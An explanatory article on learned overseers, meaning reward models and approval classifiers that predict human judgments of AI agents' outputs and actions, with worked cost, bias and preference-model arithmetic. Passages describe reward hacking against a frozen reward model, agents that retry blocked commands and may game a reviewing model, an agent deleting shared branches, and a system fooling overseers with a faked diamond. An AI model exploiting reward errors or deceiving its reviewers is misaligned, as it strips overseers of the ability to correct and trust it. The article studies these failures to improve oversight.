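# Learned models of an overseer's judgment as a substitute for asking the human

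## Why overseers are replaced by predictions of their answers

A learned overseer is a model that predicts how a person would judge an AI system's work and judges it in that person's place. Developers build such models because AI systems produce far more outputs and actions than people have time to review. The overseer is the person or group whose judgment is supposed to govern the system, the agent is the system being judged, and a query is a request for the overseer's judgment on one output or action. Developers put a small share of the possible queries to the overseer, train or instruct a model to give the same answers, and use the model for nearly all the other queries.

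Coding assistants are the most familiar case. A programmer asks the assistant to repair a failing test, and the assistant edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer until the test passes. In its manual mode, which was the default on all plans until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Each request is a query to the programmer, who acts as overseer. Most of these queries concern routine steps, but not all do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository.

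Users make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to these prompts, and they approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, where the coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it may act freely. Of 10,000 actions, 720 crossed the sandbox boundary and would each have interrupted the user. A reviewing model handled those 720 instead, approving 713 and denying 7. The agent ended up stopping to ask the user in only 3 cases.

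Overseers run short of attention as well as time. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic published these figures in support of its own product. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so people may well take more care on their own machines. The decline within the session is more informative than the overall rate, because the setting was equally artificial throughout.

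Many programmers stop answering an agent's requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, found that user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Other programmers write a standing rule. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allow every command that begins with "python", which in effect allows any Python program. The alternative to a learned overseer is therefore often no oversight at all, so a learned overseer can be an improvement even if it is worse than a careful person.

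Prediction also differs from reusing a stored answer, which settles only the cases it already covers. A prediction extends to cases that nobody ever put to the overseer, and this is the source of both its savings and its risks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) lists both methods among the ways earlier work reduced repeated permission requests.

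### Paying once for many decisions

To amortize a cost is to pay it once and spread it over everything the purchase is later used for, as a printer does with the price of a press. Here the purchase is a set of human answers. Let n be the number of answers bought at the start, c the cost of one human answer, T the number of decisions the learned overseer will make, and m the cost of running the model once. Developers also keep asking the overseer about a share a of the decisions. An audit is a query made on a randomly chosen decision, to check or retrain the learned overseer. The average cost per decision is then

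(n·c + a·T·c + T·m) / T

If n = 10,000, c = $1, a = 0.5%, T = 10 million and m = $0.001, the initial answers cost $10,000, the 50,000 audits cost $50,000, and the model calls cost $10,000. The total is $70,000, or 0.7 cents per decision. Asking the human every time would cost $1 per decision, or $10 million in total.

Dividing the total cost by T gives an average cost per decision of n·c/T + a·c + m. Only the first term shrinks as decisions accumulate, so the average never falls below a·c + m. In the example, this floor is 0.6 cents, five sixths of which pays for audits. Raising the audited share from 0.5% to 5% would bring the average to 5.2 cents. At the 0.5% share, the learned overseer becomes cheaper than asking a human every time after about 10,060 decisions, barely more than the number of answers bought to build it.

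These prices are round figures, and real ones have varied a good deal. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human label on a pair of summaries and $0.06 for a label from GPT-4, with each pair shown to the model twice in opposite orders. With the same n, a and T, the formula gives about 6.4 cents per decision at those prices, nearly all of it for model calls. The human figure left out the cost of training the annotators. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller data contract at about $500,000 and expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Spread over 10 million decisions, such a contract adds 5 cents to each. A learned overseer that works from written instructions rather than from training on labels can start with far fewer human answers, though its developers still need some to measure how often it is wrong.

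The formula leaves out the loss from a wrong decision, which is trivial in some settings and exceeds everything the method saves in others. It also doesn't account for the initial answers becoming outdated as the agent changes. Different models write in different patterns, and Lambert reports that labels work best when people give them on outputs from the model in training or a closely related one. If developers retrain the agent several times, they may have to buy part of n again each time as fresh answers, meaning human judgments of the current version's outputs, so the cost "paid once" would recur with each version.

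### Scoring in training, approving at run time

Learned overseers do two jobs. Reward models produce scores for training the agent, while approval predictors allow or block an action before the agent carries it out.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the use of these models in training into three steps. First, developers sample outputs from the agent and collect human evaluations of them, most often a choice between two answers. Second, they adjust a reward model's parameters so that its predictions match those evaluations as closely as possible. Third, they adjust the agent so that its outputs receive high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Developers can repeat the cycle with new evaluations.

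The agent's parameters don't change at run time. When the agent proposes a command, the approval predictor determines whether it runs, based on the command and the user's request. In OpenAI's internal use of Codex, the predictor approves low-risk requests, but approves high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorization (OpenAI, 2026).

The same mistake by a learned overseer has different consequences in an approval predictor and in a reward model. Suppose the overseer wrongly accepts the deletion of shared branches when the user has asked only for a tidy-up. In an approval predictor, this lets one deletion through. The damage may be serious, but it is limited to that action, and the agent becomes no more likely to delete branches afterwards. In a reward model, the same mistake rewards the agent for deleting branches, and training makes rewarded actions more frequent. The agent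 then carries the habit into every later project, including those where no reward model is running. However, testing can reveal a bad habit before anyone uses the agent, whereas a wrong approval takes effect at once.

The training use is the older of the two. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had people watch a program play Tetris and signal approval or disapproval. The program fitted a simple linear model to those signals and chose whichever move the model predicted the person would reward most. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while none of the self-taught programs in the comparison had got past 5. Three of those programs went on to clear thousands or hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after 1,500 games or more. The program did not treat silence as approval or disapproval, since the trainer might have left, and it could continue using the predicted rewards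 alone. Casper and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues (2017) with popularizing the method in its present form.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made reward modelling a research programme of its own. Its practical argument was that reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and reward, could take weeks of real time to master a single Atari video game, too long for any user to comment on every step. If a model learns what the user wants, the agent can practise against the model for as long as it needs. The programme assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. The paper concedes that the second assumption fails for some tasks, such as answering a yes-or-no question, where checking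 the bare answer is as hard as giving it.

Leike and colleagues also show that a suitable reward function always exists if acceptable behaviour is possible. One such function rewards the agent if and only if its history so far belongs to the acceptable set. They acknowledge that the proof is trivial and resolves little. It remained open whether a model could learn such a function from a feasible number of answers and then generalize correctly, and they did not claim that the programme was guaranteed to succeed.

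Approval predictors reached ordinary users of coding products in 2026. OpenAI released one for Codex in April. In August, Anthropic made its version the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

### How a prediction parts from the overseer

A learned overseer estimates p(y | x), the probability that the human overseer would give answer y to case x, where a case is an output or action together with its circumstances. It learns this from examples whose cases arose with some frequency p(x). The estimate can fail because the cases change, the agent finds cases where the estimate is already wrong, or the human overseer changes.

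Case shift occurs when the mix of cases changes but the overseer's answer to any given case stays the same, so p(x) changes while p(y | x) does not. For example, a team whose past approvals all concern a website under development might put its agent to work on a live customer database. The team's judgments haven't changed, but the model has hardly any examples of database commands, and machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on. A reward model faces this problem even if the outside world doesn't change, because training the agent changes its outputs.

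A reward model's errors do more harm when an agent seeks them out than when the cases happen to change. Suppose a reward model scores 990 of 1,000 possible answers correctly and greatly overrates the other 10. Choosing answers at random would give an overrated one 1% of the time, but an agent trained to get the highest score will tend to settle on those 10. The agent needs no intention to deceive, because maximising an imperfect score favours answers that the score overrates. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The score from the reward model rose during training while the score in the actual game plummeted. Because the reward model was frozen, no further human answers could correct the loopholes the agent had found, so Leike and colleagues recommend collecting new human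 feedback while the agent trains.

Approval predictors face a weaker form of the same pressure. When one blocks a command, the agent usually tries another way to finish the task. The new way may be safer, or the predictor may wrongly rate it as safer. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game its reviewing model and stops the agent after repeated denials.

Concept drift is a change in the answer the overseer gives to the same case, which means a change in p(y | x). For example, a team that used to let the agent publish changes directly may forbid it after a bad week. Knox and Stone called human reward functions moving targets, arguing that trainers expect more as the agent improves. In a later paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they described this as a conjecture they had not tested experimentally, but still concluded that the learning method should cope with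 a changing target and take in new answers as they arrive.

Case shift and concept drift can look alike, since in both the model begins to disagree with the overseer, but they call for different treatment of the old answers. After case shift, the old answers are still true, and the model needs more answers about the new cases. Concept drift makes some of the old answers false, so a model that keeps learning from them will keep applying a standard the overseer has abandoned.

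A model should not follow every such change. The testers in Anthropic's study blocked fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. This fits the definition of concept drift, and a model that tracked it accurately would become more permissive over a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises this problem for any tool that predicts permissions from past ones, because a long run of approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than from greater trust.

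## Which answer the model should predict

A developer who trains a learned overseer on a log of past approvals is training it to predict the answers people click in the middle of other work. At least three other answers to the same query could also reasonably count as the overseer's judgment, and a model can predict one of the four accurately while getting the others wrong.

Suppose a programmer has asked an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent asks permission to delete a folder called "old-exports". This is the sixtieth permission prompt of the afternoon, and the programmer has approved all the others. The current answer is what the programmer would say now, which is yes. The attentive answer is what the programmer would say after reading the command carefully, but without looking anything up. That answer is no, because the path shows that the folder is on a drive that several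 teams share.

The informed answer is what the overseer would say with more time and information. The programmer opens the folder, calls the team that made it, learns that they moved their files out months ago, and approves the deletion. The policy answer is what a written rule implies. The company requires a ticket for any deletion on the shared drive, and no ticket exists, so the answer is no, whatever the programmer thinks of this folder.

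The current answer and the informed answer both approve the deletion, but the current answer is right only by luck, because only the informed answer would have changed if the other team had still been using the folder. On this one case, a model that predicts the overseer's tired clicks looks as good as one that predicts what they would decide after careful investigation. Telling the two models apart requires many cases and a set of informed answers to compare them against.

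Each target needs its own data. Current answers cost almost nothing, because the product logs them anyway. To get attentive answers, developers have to show reviewers a few cases at a time, away from other work. An informed answer requires an investigation. If investigating raises the price of an answer from $1 to $50, the 10,000 initial answers in the earlier cost example would cost $500,000 instead of $10,000.

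Policy answers need few labels, but someone has to write the policy, and people can write rules as carelessly as they click to approve an action. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to let nearly any program run. The product's automatic mode ignores such broad rules. It also enforces its own rules against the user's wishes. Its classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command by hand. In both cases, the developer's policy overrides the user's answer.

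### A faithful copy of inattentive people

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers shows how far current answers can fall below a reasonable standard. Anthropic recorded whether each tester approved a planted dangerous command and checked whether its own approval classifier would block it. The testers blocked 143 of the commands. The classifier would have blocked 937, including 800 that the testers did not block and all but 6 of the 143 that they did.

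| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The tester and the classifier gave the same answer in 137 + 110 = 247 cases, or 23%. Two raters with these blocking rates would agree by chance in about 22% of cases, with both blocking in 0.136 × 0.890 = 12% and both allowing in 0.864 × 0.110 = 10%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.235 − 0.216) / (1 − 0.216), or about 0.02.

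The classifier was therefore a terrible model of the testers by the usual measure, which is how often it agreed with them. But a perfect model would have let through 910 dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as the classifier's 116, so a developer who chose between the two by that measure would have picked the worse safeguard.

This failure would be hard to notice in everyday use. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that approved everything would match them 97% of the time. The 23% figure comes from a test made up entirely of dangerous commands. Agreement on ordinary prompts would be much higher, because both sides approve nearly all of them.

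The earlier caveats also apply to this comparison. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own code at risk and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The study's designers classed all the planted commands as dangerous. Because there were no safe commands, the comparison doesn't measure false alarms, and a program that blocked every command would have scored a perfect 1,053.

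The study also doesn't show whether the testers failed to read the dangerous commands or read them without understanding what they would do. In the first case their attentive answer would have been a refusal, but in the second only their informed answer would have been. Anthropic's usage data offers some evidence of inattention, since people reject 39% of the plans an agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even early in a session the testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Training only on early answers would therefore not have produced a good model.

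### When a model outperforms the person it copies

Psychologists have found that a model built only from a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. This method is called judgmental bootstrapping and is unrelated to statistical bootstrapping, the resampling technique. The best-known study, Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

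Goldberg then compared the clinicians' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses. The average correlation was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the formulas. The formula was more accurate than the clinician it modeled in 86% of comparisons. When he fitted the formulas to only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they were still more accurate in 72% of comparisons.

An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work shows where the gain comes from. It splits a judge's accuracy, the correlation between judgment and truth, into a linear part and a remainder:

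judge's accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

model's accuracy = G·Re

Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the truth, Rs is how well a linear formula predicts the judge, and G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C measures the judge's valid insight beyond any linear formula. With the study's averages (G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77, C = 0.08), the model's accuracy is 0.31. The linear part of the judge's accuracy is only 0.24, because the judge applies the formula inconsistently, and the insight that the formula misses adds less than 0.05. Replacing the judge with the model therefore improves accuracy when inconsistency lowers the judge's accuracy by more than the extra insight raises it, as it did by a small margin in this study.

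Learning from a judge's ratings removes only some of the judge's errors. The rating of case x can be written as t(x) + b(x) + e, where t(x) is the correct rating, b(x) is an error that recurs whenever such a case comes up, and e is an error that varies with the judge's mood or tiredness. Nothing in the case predicts e, so it averages out when a model learns from many ratings. The recurring error b(x) remains because it depends on the case, as t(x) does, and nothing in the ratings separates the two. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about what some piece of information is worth, a model of them will also give that information the wrong weight.

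The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no approvals, but removing random error makes decisions worse where the overseer is usually wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches a certain kind of dangerous command 80% of the time and misses the rest at random. A model that always gives the reviewer's more likely answer will block every such command, including those the reviewer would have missed. But Anthropic's testers caught the planted commands only 13.6% of the time. A model that can't tell which of those commands people tend to catch will predict approval for all of them and block none. A developer could instead use the predicted probability of refusal, and treat 13% as a warning sign when the usual rate is 3%, but that would mean giving up the overseer's current answer as the target.

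It is also unclear how much of the judge's skill these models capture. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared judges with models of them in five studies, and the models did better on average in all five. He and a colleague had also built formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each piece of information should count for or against. These did better than the models of the judges in three of the five studies, and formulas that weighted everything equally did better than those models in all five.

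Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula using the features they had coded did. For a learned overseer, this is an argument for collecting more than a verdict from reviewers. They would be asked whether a command is reversible, whether it touches other people's data and whether the user requested it, and a rule would combine their answers.

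Later reviews support the general finding. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a 2007 working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth, collected 259 judgment tasks from 78 publications and found an average accuracy of 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the models. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from the equation above instead of testing the models on new cases, which they acknowledge is the only real test. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) concluded that models beat both experts and novices.

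Developers of learned overseers can draw only limited conclusions from this literature, for two reasons. First, Karelaia and Hogarth found that the model's advantage was larger when experimenters gave the judges the relevant facts than when the judges had to find them. Reviewing a command mostly means finding the relevant facts, such as the shared drive in the path. Second, these models were simple formulas that could not represent a person's quirks. A large neural network given the time of day or the session length can learn that people grow lax, and its predictions will then include the laxness that a simpler model would have averaged out.

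### The human in the counterfactual loop

If what people say under pressure is a poor target, a developer can have the model predict what they would say without the pressure. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed one way to do this in an essay available on Arbital as *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a probability of perhaps 0.001%. On heads, a person receives the relevant context and answers, possibly long after the system has acted. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts the answer the person would give after heads and acts on that prediction.

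The coin gives the prediction a definite meaning. The model predicts what the overseer says when the coin comes up heads, rather than the vague "what the overseer would say on reflection." The coin sometimes does come up heads, so developers can use each consultation to audit the model's predictions. Consultations are so rare that each can be long.

Most of the advantages Christiano claims come from predicting the answer a person would give with time to think. A person who answers one query in 100,000 can spend hours on it, while the system uses the predicted answer within seconds. One person can oversee many machines, and a committee or even an electorate could take that person's place. Unlike a fixed rule, the predicted answer can change with circumstances, and nobody has to write down in advance everything that might make an action objectionable. He argues that, with a strong enough predictor,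 this may be better than having a person approve each action, because that person would have to hurry.

He also suggests a test for whether a predictor is ready. The tester records the circumstances of some decisions, has people deliberate on them at length, and checks whether the machine or a person judging on the spot comes closer to the deliberated answer. If the machine does, the case against automating the decision becomes much weaker. Anthropic's study was a crude version of this test that used the designers' view that a command was clearly dangerous in place of deliberation.

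The main objection is that every prediction error becomes an oversight error. If the model wrongly predicts approval, the action goes ahead as if a person had approved it. Arbital's text concedes that the predictor is a new point of failure but calls it a minor addition, since human oversight can already fail in many ways, such as when the person misunderstands the situation. This seems to understate the risk from a weak predictor, because its mistakes affect its decisions on every machine that runs it, while a person's misunderstanding affects only the queries that person answers.

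Rare consultations are also unlikely to reveal the predictor's mistakes. If the system has a 0.001% chance of consulting the human on each decision, it will do so about 100 times in 10 million decisions. A predictor that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions would make about 10,000 mistakes over the same period, and there is only about a 10% chance that any of them would be among the 100 consultations. Christiano replies that a capable system needs few direct observations, just as someone who has heard "please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them without ever having seen one dropped. This may be true of how the system learns to predict, but a developer who wants to confirm that it has learned correctly still needs enough consultations to find its errors.

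### When the overseer would be fooled as well

Even an informed overseer judges from evidence that can mislead, and a model that perfectly predicts the overseer's answer will repeat any resulting mistake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers sequences of actions that are too complicated for people to follow and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model, the learned overseer, learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose video should get a good rating. If some sequence of actions replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the video looks fine, and the learned overseer correctly predicts that people would rate it highly.

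In such a case the system may contain the missing fact, since it could hardly have predicted the video without representing the swap in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask whether developers could train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. The natural method is to train it on simple situations where people know the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

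Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts what the system represents about the vault into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. On simple cases people believe the truth, so the two give identical answers and the training data cannot favour either. If the diamond has been secretly swapped, the direct translator reports that it is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe. Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the data better. This is the same problem of systematic error as in the bootstrapping studies, but here it arises even when every training answer is correct.

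One reply is to give the overseer more information, through extra cameras, more careful reviewers and longer investigations. Christiano and colleagues accept that this helps but doubt that it would be enough against a system able to find ever more elaborate plans. Another reply, which they consider plausible, is that training may produce the direct translator anyway, since the system already represents the facts and translating them could be easier than simulating a person. They object only that nobody can guarantee this.

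Other replies try to change the training so that it favours honest reporters. The Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, offered prizes for such ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* pairs each main family with a counterexample. One family rewards reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake. A reporter could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers and making up any story that fits the video. Another proposal penalizes answers that jump when the internal state changes slightly. But a system might store its picture of the world as sentences, where inserting "not" is a slight change that should reverse the answer.

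These counterexamples are possibilities, and experiments on actual language models suggest that the usual outcome is more encouraging. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple linear classifiers that read the models' internal activations, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the output was wrong. Cywiński and Ryd (2025) recovered a secret word from the internals of a model that gave hints about the word but would not state it.

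In both experiments, though, the researchers knew the correct answer and had trained the model to withhold it, so they could check whether their method worked. The vault problem concerns facts that no person can check. The experiments make it more likely that a usable signal exists in such cases, but they can't show that a method that works on checkable facts will also work on uncheckable ones. Until other evidence shows this, a learned overseer is best suited to judgments that depend on things a careful person could see, such as which drive a command affects.

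### Whose answer, when overseers disagree

So far the overseer has been one person, or a group that agrees on its answers. In practice, developers usually collect answers from many people and combine them, most often by majority vote. Combining answers can make them more accurate. The average of the ratings from all 29 of Goldberg's clinicians had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical clinician and 0.31 for the typical clinician's model. Modelling the average brought no further gain, because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

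But the clinicians were all trying to estimate the same fact. When people disagree because they hold different standards, averaging removes the disagreement itself. Suppose ten people judge a comment and four call it toxic. A majority vote records the comment as acceptable, so the model's training data doesn't include the objection. Training the model to predict "40% toxic" preserves the split but not who was on each side. The four could be scattered at random, or they could be the only judges who belong to the group the comment insults.

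*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that on tasks such as judging toxic comments, identifying misinformation or making medical diagnoses, up to a third of expert annotators disagree with one another on an average example. It also cites earlier work on a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 against the majority's labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The same classifier scored 0.73 once the evaluation also counted its errors on people outside the majority, which the majority's labels had hidden.

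They instead model every annotator separately. The system combines a language model with methods from film recommendation to predict how each person in the dataset would label a comment none of them has seen. A developer then specifies a jury, for instance twelve seats, half for women and a quarter for Black jurors. The system fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts each one's answer and combines the answers into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition to show how much the verdict depends on which annotators are picked. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

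Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default. This changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The models of individual annotators had an average error of 0.62 when predicting the chosen jurors' ratings, against 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. They also predicted the combined labels, the conventional measure of accuracy, with less error (0.27 against 0.41).

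The system predicts each juror's answer with an error of 0.62, so it will sometimes attribute to people views they don't hold. The method also requires a dataset that records who gave each label and something about them, which many datasets do not. Nor does it determine who should sit on the jury. The programmer who wants the disk space and the team that shares the drive may give different answers about "old-exports" even after both have looked into it, and more data about either will not settle whose answer counts. The developer has to make that choice deliberately and in a form that other people can inspect and dispute, whereas with a majority vote, whoever recruited the annotators makes it, usually without knowing it.

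## Reward models that predict preferences

Once developers have decided whose answers count, they have to collect them in a form a model can learn from. Someone who gives an essay 7 out of 10 today may give a similar one 6 next week. People find it easier to say which of two outputs is better, so most reward models learn from choices between pairs.

### From choices to scores

The developer gives the agent a prompt, samples two outputs, a and b, and asks a person which is better. The reward model is usually a language model altered to return a single number, the score r, for each output. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns a pair of scores into a predicted choice:

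P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If a scores 1.2 and b scores 0.2, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers a. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks a and 1.31 if the person picks b. Training adjusts the model to lower the total loss over all the pairs. Each pair pushes the two scores with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the option the person rejected. This force is 0.27 if the person picks a and 0.73 if the person picks b, so an unexpected answer changes the model nearly three times as much.

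Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, and both outputs could still be terrible. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that the model learns to rank two options but not what makes a response good in an absolute sense.

The developer then trains the agent to raise its score, minus a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. For an output y, the quantity to maximize is

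r(y) − β·ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the agent now produces y, π₀(y) is the probability at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the agent does best by making π(y) proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Suppose a and b are the only two outputs and were equally likely at the start. With β = 1, the trained agent produces a 73% of the time, exactly as often as people prefer it. With β = 0.1, it produces a 99.995% of the time, so a moderate preference has become a fixed habit. The penalty limits the case shift that training causes.

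Some developers skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the agent directly on the human choices. This method rearranges the relation above so that the change in the agent's own probabilities replaces the score. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it as increasingly popular.

### Where human answers break the formula

The formula assumes that every output can be scored on a single scale of quality. If people prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time, the two score differences add up to 2, so the model predicts that people prefer a to c 88% of the time. But people sometimes prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. If each of these preferences holds 73% of the time, the best-fitting scores are all equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) attributes such circular preferences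 to near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, to questions with several defensible answers, and to groups of annotators who want different things.

It also assumes that inconsistency in people's answers depends only on the difference in score. Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer a and 40% firmly prefer b. The fitted difference is 0.41, the same as if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose a 60% of the time. Or suppose one pair of programs differs only by a serious but well-hidden bug, and another only by a rude greeting. If reviewers choose the bug-free program 55% of the time and the polite one 90%, the fitted differences are 0.2 and 2.2, so the agent would get eleven times as much reward for making the greeting polite as for removing the bug.

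Human choices are also hard to predict. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and none reached 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. When they added each answer's length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal, the best model rose to 0.84. These measurements helped predict what people chose, but an agent can change its answers' length or refuse more often without making its answers any better.

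### What the human supplies

The scalar reward models described so far need only the human's choices between answers as training data. Liu and colleagues estimate that on the order of 100,000 carefully selected and checked pairs are enough to train a strong one. These models take little compute to run, but they output only a number, which doesn't show why one answer scored higher than another.

A generative judge is a language model that writes out an analysis before it gives a verdict. Developers can use an existing language model as the judge, needing human choices only to test it. They can also train it on the same kind of human choices as a scalar model, rewarding it whenever its verdict matches the human's. This training does not check the judge's reasoning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went badly. The judge correctly prefers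 the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic reply uses bullet points.

Another way is to give the judge written standards. A principle, such as "choose the less harmful answer", applies to every case, so people can write as little as a page of text. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular request should contain. Rubrics take more writing because each kind of request needs its own, and developers often have language models draft them. In the Skywork project, language models wrote a guideline for each pair they processed, and people who checked a sample of 500 rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. Liu and colleagues also report that, just before their own release, two models that use rubrics as checklists led the ranking on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

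In the most demanding form, the human gives a reason with every choice. In Lai and colleagues' method, the judge receives a reward only if its verdict is right and a second model confirms that its reasoning covers the decisive point in a reference explanation. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter judge using HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons. Training on verdicts alone raised the judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasoning also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training on reasons as well brought accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%.

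Few datasets contain human reasons, however. HelpSteer3 does, and Google's Gemini-3-Pro merged its reviewers' comments into one explanation. For most of the other data, Gemini-3-Pro was told which answer people had chosen and wrote the explanation itself. The judge therefore learned mostly Gemini's account of why people chose as they did. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a choice can have several valid reasons, but reply that the strongest judges seldom fail the check. Those judges are also language models, though, and may give the same reasons as Gemini even when people had different ones in mind.

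### From human labels to AI labels

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) made written principles a standard tool. The company had previously paid people to compare answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In the new method, a model first criticized and revised its own answers using the principles, and the developers trained it on the revisions. The model then picked the less harmful answer in each of many pairs, using one principle drawn at random for each pair. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), there were about 16 principles, and people still supplied the helpfulness labels.

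A year later, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* extended AI labels to helpfulness and to summaries. Its labelling model matched the human preference on 78% of pairs of summaries, while people agreed with one another on 73–77%. Agreement was lower for the other two tasks, at best about 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. Agreement also depended heavily on the size of the labelling model. In *RLCD* (2023), a reward model trained on labels from a model with 7 billion parameters agreed with people about harmlessness only 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, even though the labelling prompt included worked examples. With a labeller of 30 billion parameters, agreement was 57%.

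By 2025 and 2026, developers were increasingly using automatic checks as the reward where a program could verify the result, as with a maths answer or code that must pass tests. They still used learned reward models where no such check existed, but much of the data for those models came from machines. In more than 99% of the pairs that Liu and colleagues collected from public sources, a language model had written the prompt or an answer, and machines had also supplied many of the labels. People were increasingly checking and steering this material instead of producing all of it.

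### Turning thousands of human answers into millions

The Skywork project is the best-documented large example. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all with labels of uncertain quality. In each of eight rounds, people checked some of the pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgment themselves. Language models then labelled many more pairs, with up to eight similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on these machine labels, tested it on the human-checked pairs, and searched for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. This stage produced about a million pairs.

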